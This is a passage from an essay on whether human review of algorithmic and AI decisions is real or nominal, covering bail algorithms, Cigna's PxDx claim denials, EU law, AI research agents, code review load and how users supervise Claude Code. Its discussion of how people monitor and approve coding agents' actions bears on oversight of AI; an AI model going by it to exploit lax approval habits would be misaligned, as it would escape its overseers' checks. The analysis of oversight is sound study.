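So human judgement could add nothing on average across a profession even if some members' judgement is valuable. A court that removed judges' discretion would lose the good judgement of the best 10 percent, while one that kept it would have to accept the worse judgement of the rest. A court could instead give the power to overrule only to judges with good records. An audit firm would find this harder, because auditors often never learn whether a reserve was right. These results suggest that years of experience wouldn't be a safe substitute for such a record.

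The comparison also separates prediction from the narrower kind of judgement that Agrawal's team described. A judge who overrules the algorithm only because she thinks the city should release more people would score the same as the algorithm, since the comparison holds the release rate fixed. The study tests whether judges can tell which defendants are risky, but it doesn't address how much risk is acceptable in return for jailing fewer people before trial.

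### The fate of chess teams

People often point to chess as evidence that humans and computers work best together. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of players and programs, finishing ahead of teams with grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, later argued that they won because they had a better way of working with their machines.

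The amateurs probably had little chess knowledge to add to their programs, but they knew which program to trust in which kind of position, and that knowledge was largely independent of the programs' mistakes. The usual account is that the programs then became so strong that anyone who overruled them was almost always wrong. Few such tournaments have been held since to test this, but the formula would predict it, because as a system's errors shrink, a person's errors must be more independent of the system's for their judgement to help.

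Chess is an unusually simple case because the rules fix the aim, so a player who can't improve on the computer's moves has nothing left to decide.

### Where AI research still needs people

Research is nearly the opposite, since part of the work is deciding what would count as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on the model Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. One of each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's version.

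The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' early hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers.

Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small datasets. One planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five hours. It used just over a third of its budget for the model.

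The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later named. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a paper. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. They had the criticism they needed but gave serious and trivial objections about the same weight. The AI reviewers might also have rejected any paper they were given. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell, because they had only two papers and both were bad.

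Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second attempt at one of the papers, with a different model and software, failed in similar ways, so the first model was probably not the only problem. Kirgis's team plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the result could change quickly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the company's own staff, who use AI agents every day. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those the agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention.

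That figure doesn't show that the agents would have failed without help, because a researcher may step in simply to save time. It also means that people left the agents alone on a large minority of the successful tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with unclear outcomes.

The figure also doesn't distinguish between reasons for stepping in. A researcher might correct an agent that has used the wrong data, which makes the result more accurate, or see the first results and decide to study something else, which changes the aim. Better models should reduce corrections, but they might lead to more changes of aim, because people who get results sooner have more chances to change their minds.

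### Who decides what an outcome is worth

Systems already do part of the judgement that Agrawal and colleagues distinguish from prediction. The simplest way to automate it is to copy it from people. Agarwal's team used radiologists' past recommendations to infer how they weighed false alarms against missed conditions. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition, which implies recommending follow-up when the chance of disease is above one in three. A hospital could build that threshold into its software, which would then apply the median radiologist's values to every patient, including those whose own doctor would have been more cautious.

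A recommendation can also contain a judgement that its user never sees. The bail algorithm estimates a risk, but somebody has to choose the cut-off that turns the estimate into "release" or "detain". In the city that Angelova's team studied, judges' release rates fell sharply at the cut-off. Albright argues that recommendations may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, as well as what the judge believes. For example, a judge might expect more blame for releasing someone against the algorithm's recommendation. If so, the people who set the cut-off have some influence over how much risk the courts accept.

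Language models go further because they can act on a vague request. Nobody told Kirgis's agents how to weigh an ambitious idea that might fail against a modest one that would probably work. They had to do this second kind of work themselves and did it badly, in effect choosing modest negative results that the experts didn't think worth publishing.

Systems may well get better at working out what a particular client wants, since that is a prediction the client can check. It is harder when people want different things. A bank's managers may prefer a small reserve against a loan and its regulator a large one, and a perfect forecast of the loan's losses wouldn't show whose preference should count for more. A system could suggest a compromise, but somebody with authority would still have to accept it.

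OpenAI says its people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of the text its agents produce, which seems to support this, although a plan is always much shorter than the code that carries it out. People can keep this authority long after they stop improving the accuracy of the work. But even if OpenAI's managers keep making all these decisions, they might have to base them on summaries the agents wrote.

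## The difference between real and nominal judgement

Managers who work from an agent's summaries may be making decisions or only signing off on decisions already made. A human sign-off is nominal when it couldn't change the outcome, or in practice never does. Real judgement requires enough information, time and skill to reach a different answer, and the authority to act on it. The person should also sometimes decide differently from the system, at least when it is wrong.

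An outsider can check each of these conditions. The last column shows how a review of the hotel loan could fail them.

| Condition | What to check | How the review could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether the reviewer sees the evidence as well as the answer | The auditor gets a summary without the customer's letter |
| Time | How long the reviewer spends, compared with how long the file takes to read | The auditor has three minutes for forty pages |
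| Skill | Whether the reviewer can form a view of such a case alone | The junior doesn't know what a normal reserve would be |
| Authority | What happens to reviewers who disagree | Only a manager can change the figure, and never does |
| Use | Whether the reviewer rejects wrong answers | The auditor signs off a reserve with an obvious mistake |

A reviewer can't make up for failing one condition by doing well on another. For example, a partner with thirty years' experience can't judge forty pages in three minutes, and a junior who spends all day on them still lacks the expertise. Authority can be real even when it is inconvenient to use. The credit staff in Williams's thesis needed approval to override ratings, but some still overrode them.

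Real judgement can be bad judgement. The bail judges who overruled the algorithm changed outcomes, but most of them did worse than the algorithm would have.

### What a low override rate can hide

Firms often count how many of a system's answers their staff reject. Suppose two auditors, using different systems, each review 10,000 answers and correct 90 of them. Neither changes a right answer by mistake.

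| | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 100 | 900 |
| Errors the auditor corrects | 90 | 90 |
| Errors that remain | 10 | 810 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Let *a* be the share of answers that the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer changes by mistake. The override rate is

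*ac* + (1 − *a*)*f*

A firm can't work out *c* from the override rate alone. A low rate could mean that the system rarely makes mistakes or that nobody is checking it. A high rate doesn't prove that review is good, because the reviewer may be changing right answers.

The firm can measure *c* by planting cases whose answers it knows to be wrong. Out of 50 planted errors, the careful auditor would catch about 45 and the careless one about five. Even five planted errors are useful, because a reviewer who catches half of all errors would miss all five only about once in 32 tests. But reviewers may pay more attention if they know about the test, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

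Review times can show that a reviewer couldn't have read the file, but a long review doesn't prove that anyone was paying attention. The firm can also check whether overrides were right, but it would need to recheck a random sample of approvals too, because overrides don't show what the reviewer missed.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In many American states, a doctor has to review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled some of these reviews with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses Cigna thought justified it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, one of Cigna's medical directors signed the denial, usually in a batch.

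According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per claim, the work would have taken 20,000 hours. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes as the time for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a later article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Some medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job.

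Former employees told ProPublica that the directors denied PxDx claims without seeing patients' records. By their account, the directors lacked the information and time to reject a denial, though they may have had the skill and authority.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to find one. An outside reviewer then read his records and decided the test was necessary, and Cigna paid. The doctor who handled the appeal seems to have considered his case individually and still reached a poor decision.

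People at Cigna did exercise real judgement when they wrote the list. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage that Cigna had been paying for without review. They estimated it would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, but would create "a negative customer experience". They added the test, and that decision largely settled thousands of later claims before any doctor signed a denial.

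### Cigna's reply and the court case

Cigna (2023) responded in July that the media had misrepresented a process for paying doctors faster. In a separate fact sheet, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. The check happens after patients have received care, and their doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also says that PxDx only matches codes and doesn't involve algorithms or AI.

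These points matter for assessing how much harm PxDx did, but they don't show that the directors exercised judgement. A simple list can settle a decision as completely as a language model can. The 94 percent figure counts payments that the software made without a doctor, whereas the relevant figure would be how often a director refused to sign a denial.

In many claims, the code may be so plainly wrong that there is nothing to judge and a second of review is enough, as Cigna could argue. But then the doctor only repeats the software's check. A small number of successful appeals would not show that the denials were right, because few patients appeal. Cigna expected 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. PBS cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2 percent of the more than 49 million denials that health insurers issued in 2021.

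Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of their case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its directors did so. The judge found that Cigna's reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also let some patients sue under a California law that allows only competent, licensed professionals to deny care on medical grounds. If the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, as the patients alleged, they couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

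The judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so he didn't decide whether the 1.2-second figure was accurate. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatment, though he let them try again. Three of the six patients couldn't sue over PxDx, because Cigna provided evidence that it hadn't used PxDx on their claims and they had no evidence to the contrary.

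In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The California court has not yet decided how much the directors really reviewed. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The patients planned to ask the court in October 2026 to let them represent others whose claims Cigna had denied this way, and the trial was due in November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

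### When a score is already a decision

European law addresses the same problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one exception, but a person who consents can still ask for a human to intervene.

The word "solely" may leave a loophole, because a firm could pay someone to approve every result. European data protection authorities said in guidelines on automated decisions that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A person could hardly consider all the data without enough time.

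The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. When a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer someone a contract. Otherwise, people could lose their protection, because only SCHUFA could explain the score and it wouldn't have to.

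The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Like a low override rate, this refusal rate doesn't show how carefully bank staff considered the applications. A bank that examined every applicant and usually agreed with SCHUFA could have the same rate as one that followed the score without examining anyone. The ruling doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but it makes it harder for a scoring company to avoid its duties by saying that a bank employee made the decision.

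### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU AI Act sets further rules for high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Under Article 14, developers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires developers to help overseers stay aware of it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

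Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since flawed recommendations misled even the AI-trained doctors in Qazi's trial. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or requires firms to measure how many errors their overseers catch. A firm could therefore train its staff, give them an override button and still not know whether they notice mistakes.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

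### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that they require oversight that, according to the evidence, people can't provide reliably. A government agency can then defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that a human oversees it. Green thinks agencies should have to justify an algorithm before using it, provide evidence that their planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

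In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M. C. Elish examines who takes the blame when a system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human protects the technology by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of Elish's examples, the operators received much of the blame, although a misleading indicator light had made it hard for them to tell that a valve was stuck open. AccComp's accountants risked similar blame for the reports they could no longer check.

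The Cigna case partly supports Green. The requirement for a doctor's review led to signed letters that gave patients the impression that a doctor had considered their claims. But the case also suggests a reply to Green, because patients could sue over the missing review only because their plans and California law required one. Without such rules, Cigna could have openly decided claims by the list alone. This reply holds only if people find out what happened, which here required journalists to obtain internal figures.

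Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that, besides catching errors, a human can protect people's dignity or slow a process down. For example, someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain their situation to a person. Green's criticism still applies if the reviewer doesn't read the explanation, since a nominal reviewer does little for either purpose.

Elish's argument still leaves room to blame individuals, which matters because people may check more carefully when they are responsible for the result. If nobody blamed the auditor who signed off a bad reserve, the next auditor might not open the file. It is fair to blame an auditor who had the file, the time and the training but didn't look, and much less fair if the firm had allowed only three minutes. In California, the patients sued Cigna's companies rather than the doctors who signed the letters.

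Green's argument is strongest against rules that treat the mere presence of a human as a safeguard. It is weaker against a rule requiring firms to show how many errors their reviewers catch, which is close to what he recommends for governments.

### When output grows faster than review

Reviewers can also run out of time because the system makes everyone else more productive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and more than 196,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the program.

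In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. By the end of that period, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests.

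| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

A typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so the reviewers hadn't become lazy. But they typically approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the percentages and the volumes cover the same months, the number of pull requests with human comments rose by about two-thirds, while the number without them roughly quadrupled.

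An approval without a comment isn't necessarily nominal, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. There was little sign that people approved AI-written code without checking it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9 percent more human comments.

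Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they still merged most pull requests. Perhaps automated review worked well and the company hadn't needed so much human review before. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and so rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The case also comes from one company with generous AI budgets. Even if quality holds up, the company could lose some expertise with less human review, since developers also learn about each other's code by reviewing it.

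*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in public AI research projects on GitHub. Pull requests with signs of AI use were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to have a human review. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it. It may therefore reflect how those people work more than how programmers in general treat AI-written code.

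### How experienced users supervise coding agents

A coding agent's user can supervise it by approving each action in advance or by watching it work and stepping in. In 2026, Anthropic published data on how people supervise its agent, Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions. According to Blockchain News, that share exceeds 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions, who also interrupt Claude in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

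Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* suggests that these users may be saving their attention for the moments when something looks wrong. That could be a better use of their judgement than approving every harmless step. But users who have turned approvals off can't stop Claude by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked working this way probably gave up long before their 750th session.

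Part of the change could also come from users adjusting the product's settings to suit themselves. Anthropic notes, in a text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default. To find out whether users supervise well, researchers would need to know whether users interrupt Claude when it is making a mistake.

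Anthropic has since changed that default on several of its plans, according to its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In auto mode, Claude can work for longer without stopping for approval. Anthropic reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests and says that manual review can become habitual, though it adds that most requests were probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate therefore doesn't show whether users read the requests, because careful users could also have approved 97 percent if almost all the commands were harmless. Anthropic also says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but it was testing its own product. The number of harmful commands each method stops is a more useful measure than the approval rate.

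## What helps workers keep their judgement

Some remedies for overreliance help people reject a wrong answer in front of them, while others are meant to keep or build the skill they will need later. A remedy that works for one purpose may do nothing for the other, and few studies have measured both. For example, stopping a harmful command protects today's work, but the system's supervisor may still be worse at spotting such a command a year from now.

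### Explanations that match what the user knows

An explanation can help a user check the system's answer and learn from it. If the loan system's explanation is that a borrower with one large customer is fragile, the junior can look for such a customer in the hotel group's file and remember the connection for the next file.

People with different levels of experience use different explanations. In *The Differential Use And Effect Of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) gave insolvency software to 64 partners and managers and 82 less experienced staff. While users were entering information, the software could explain what a term meant or how the facts were related. After making a recommendation, it could explain its reasoning. The less experienced staff used the early explanations more, including basic definitions, and the partners and managers used the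 later ones more.

People followed the software's recommendations more closely when explanations were available, and experts who read more of the later explanations followed the recommendations even more closely. Following recommendations more closely is an improvement only if they are right.

In *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (a 2018 working paper that became a journal article in 2023), Arnold, Collier and colleagues tried to use the same software for teaching. They varied two features. In some versions, explanations appeared automatically and became more advanced over three days, from definitions to the strategy behind a whole decision. In others, users had to look them up. Some versions also arranged 25 pieces of information on the screen according to how 14 experts related them, while the rest listed them alphabetically.

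Sixty-seven accountants, with an average of 21 months in insolvency work, each used one version during a three-day course. Before and after the course, they arranged the 25 items on a screen by how closely related they thought the items were. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 for similarity to the experts' arrangement and treated a score above 0.3 as strong agreement.

| Screen | Explanations | People | Score after | Change |
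|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | On request | 12 | 0.197 | −0.015 |
| Alphabetical | Automatic | 20 | 0.248 | +0.018 |
| Expert layout | On request | 13 | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Expert layout | Automatic | 22 | 0.274 | +0.036 |

The layout made a clearer difference than the explanations. The paper reports p-values of 0.01 for the layout and 0.10 for the explanations, but these appear to be one-tailed, meaning they count only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.03 and 0.20, so the apparent effect of the explanations could easily be due to chance.

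People who used the expert layout spent much of the course looking at the arrangement that the final test rewarded, so they may also have remembered it without understanding why experts group the facts that way. Everyone finished the course by working through two cases without the software, which would be a better test of skill, but the paper reports results only for the arrangements. Firms chose which session to send their staff to, so the researchers couldn't assign people to versions at random. Nobody took the course without the software, so the experiment can't show whether the best version teaches as much as doing the work by hand.

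An expert layout also takes more work to build than a list, because a firm has to find out how its experts organise each kind of decision. Arnold and colleagues accept that users may find it less intuitive.

### When explanations make people less careful

Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answer law-school admission test questions. Each condition had about 100 participants. Everyone with AI help saw a recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the AI.

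On the beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time when they saw only the AI's recommendation and score, and 88 percent of the time when the AI also explained its preferred answer. Explanations made no significant overall difference on the other tasks either, even when a human expert wrote them. But on the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

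Citations had a similar effect on doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). The 46 doctors answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly on their own and 82.6 percent with a language model. Doctors who were wrong switched to the model's right answer 34 percent of the time when it had no supporting citation and 77 percent of the time when it had one. But doctors also resisted fewer of the model's wrong recommendations when these had a supporting citation, 35 percent compared with 92 percent without one.

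Whether citations help overall depends on who is usually right when the doctor and the model disagree. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the model is right, leaving out those in which both are wrong. A citation adds 43 percentage points to the doctors' success in those cases and takes 57 points from it in the rest, so it helps when

0.43*q* > 0.57(1 − *q*)

or when *q* is above 57 percent. This is a rough guide, because answers with good citations may differ from other answers in ways that also affect whether doctors accept them.

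*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An auditor can check a link to the page with the guarantee in seconds, but would have to go back through the file to check a fluent paragraph about the hotel group's prospects. The link isn't a complete safeguard, because a real guarantee may still be worth less than the system's answer implies.

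### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

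With an AI system, the most direct version is to make the worker decide first. The junior would have to write down a reserve for the hotel loan before the system showed its 30 percent. The junior's estimate would then be independent of the system's, at least on that file. The firm would also have a record of what the junior would have done alone, which it needs to tell whether the junior agreed with the system or deferred to it.

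Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested this and two other forcing steps with 199 people online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient on three-quarters of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

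| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps helped people resist wrong advice, though people without AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, so if that gain was real, people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. People who stop to think will sometimes reject a good suggestion, and the averages imply that accuracy on the questions where the AI was right fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent.

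The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. People also rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex than the others, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. As with restrictive systems, staff preferences are a poor guide to what helps them.

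Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a 373-participant study of psychiatric risk assessment in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about which patients might become violent, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counts the evidence on forcing steps as positive but notes that researchers seldom measure how the steps work in practice.

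*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion in medical diagnosis. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources. However, doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone, so changing the order doesn't guarantee that doctor and AI together will outperform either one alone.

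Deciding first takes time. Suppose the junior needs 60 minutes to set a reserve by hand and 15 minutes to review the system's answer. Deciding first on every loan then takes 75 minutes per loan, longer than working without the system. Doing so on only one loan in five brings the average down to 27 minutes. Sutton and colleagues regard deliberately slow technology as unacceptable in professional firms that compete on efficiency, and a firm would probably object to deciding first on every loan, though it might accept one in five.

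Making people decide first should also protect their skill, because they have to practise it. Buçinca's participants spent about 15 minutes on the whole study, so their results can't show whether it does.

### Dividing the cases

A firm can also use a system to decide what people should focus on. The largest test of this is the MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

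*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

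| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women it correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI-supported method found 29 percent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Reading 100 mammograms twice takes 200 readings. A 44 percent cut leaves 112, so only about one mammogram in eight seems to have had a second reader.

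There were 82 interval cancers with AI-supported screening and 93 without it. The difference could be chance, because the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, although Lund University presents the result as fewer missed cancers. The trial did meet its target of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20 percent worse. The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but it could partly come from finding small cancers that would never have caused harm.

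This is still much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, because it comes from real patients and their outcomes. The arrangement kept a radiologist on every case and reserved the second opinion for the cases most likely to need it. An audit firm could copy this by having one auditor read every loan file and using the system to select which ones a partner also reads. The system would probably not select a loan it had wrongly rated low-risk, so the firm would also have to send the partner a few low-rated files at random.

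The trial's results don't show what happened to the radiologists' own skill. The radiologists read far fewer images than before, and they read them with the AI's marks. Arnold and Sutton's seventh proposition predicts that their unaided reading would get worse under those conditions, but researchers would have to test them without the AI to find out.

A system could also withhold its advice on some cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) lists possible reasons, including the system's uncertainty, the difficulty of the task and the characteristics of the user. Another reason could be to give the user practice. A system that withheld advice on every tenth loan would leave the auditor to assess that loan alone, whether or not the system could have given the right answer.

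### Practice on simulated cases

Some work is too risky for beginners to practise on. In insolvency, an accountant takes over a failing company and decides whether to close it, sell it or keep it running. Arnold and colleagues explain that, in about half of cases, the accountant is responsible for any losses the company makes in the meantime. Australian firms therefore don't normally involve staff in these decisions until they have at least five years' experience.

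INCASE, a training program that Arnold, Sutton and others developed, lets juniors try such decisions earlier. It re-enacts real cases with videos of interviews with the company's customers and lenders, copies of documents, and bids from possible buyers. The learner recommends what to do at each stage, then finds out what the manager in charge decided and why. A case that originally lasted several weeks takes the learner about two hours. The approach comes from medical schools, which were the first to use re-enacted cases to give students experience sooner.

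In their 2018 essay, Sutton and colleagues report that 12 re-enacted cases significantly improved how insolvency staff with one to three years' experience mentally organised the key information. They call the result preliminary and say the improvement falls short of expertise.

The three-day course in the experiment on explanations also ran on INCASE. Everyone worked through the same simulated cases, but those who had neither the expert layout nor automatic explanations ended slightly further from the experts than they began. There were only 12 of them, so the decline means little, but simulated cases alone don't guarantee improvement. Two features of the course were more promising, as learners had to make their own recommendation before consulting the software and give reasons for their final decision afterwards. This resembles the way Shen and Tamkin's most successful programmers made sure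 they understood the code AI wrote for them.

Simulations also take staff away from paying work. A firm may be reluctant to send juniors on a three-day course if half of them will leave once they qualify.

### Practice on real work

The evidence for regular practice without the system is more indirect. Arnold and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Stuart and Prawitt compared auditors from two firms. One firm had much more formal procedures and left less room for independent judgement. Both groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but auditors from the more formal firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. This is consistent with the idea that people learn to handle difficult cases by exercising judgement on ordinary ones. But the study covered only two firms, so differences in recruitment or training could also explain the result.

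None of these studies assigned some professionals to do a fixed share of their work unaided and then compared their skills with their colleagues'. A firm could run such a trial fairly cheaply by choosing half its auditors at random to do one loan in ten without the system, then testing everyone on the same unfamiliar files after a year.

### Letting experts choose when to take part

Sutton and colleagues warn in the extended theory that letting experienced people decide which cases need their attention works only for a while, because experts who can opt out will gradually stop taking part and lose their skills. They quote Hancock, who argued that users whom a system rarely requires to respond "will rarely respond when required".

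They have little direct evidence for this prediction. Sauer and Chavaillaz found that people were less prepared to make decisions after a skill lay-off, but this finding concerns the effects of opting out, not how often experts opt out. AccComp automated the work for a whole department, so its accountants never had a free choice between cases.

The data on Claude Code are closer to a test of the theory, and they only partly agree with it. Experienced users approved fewer steps in advance than new users, as Sutton and colleagues would expect, but they also interrupted the agent more often. The data don't show whether any of them lost skill.

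The warning is therefore plausible but unproven. Experts could sensibly leave simple loans to the system and work carefully on the difficult ones. To find out which is more common, researchers would need to record the same experts' choices over several years, including whether they start to leave difficult cases to the system too. Until then, a firm can avoid the problem by choosing which cases experts handle without the system.

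### What audit firms say they do

For *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic (2025) interviewed seven audit partners, four auditors and managers, two technology specialists and a senior manager at a professional organisation about how they deal with the risks that TTD describes. Most of them worked for one of the four largest accounting firms.

The interviewees were fairly confident and said their firms kept AI tools narrow, made them optional and trained auditors to use them. In one example, an AI does the first check of a large set of expense documents and an auditor reviews the results. One manager said the firm avoided tools that work like "huge black boxes", because clients wouldn't accept them and they wouldn't meet audit documentation standards.

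This conflicts with earlier reports that firms increasingly require staff to use particular systems. But the earlier studies mostly concerned software that organises the whole audit, while the interviewees were talking about newer tools for single tasks. Both accounts could be true, because a firm could require the audit software and leave the newer tools optional.

The interviews also suggest that optional use may not last. A partner responsible for technology said that tools often take several years to be ready for mandatory use, and that some never get that far because audits vary so much. The partner was describing how tools develop, not a policy to protect auditors' skills. Even now, use is not fully optional, because managers who decline to use a tool have to explain why.

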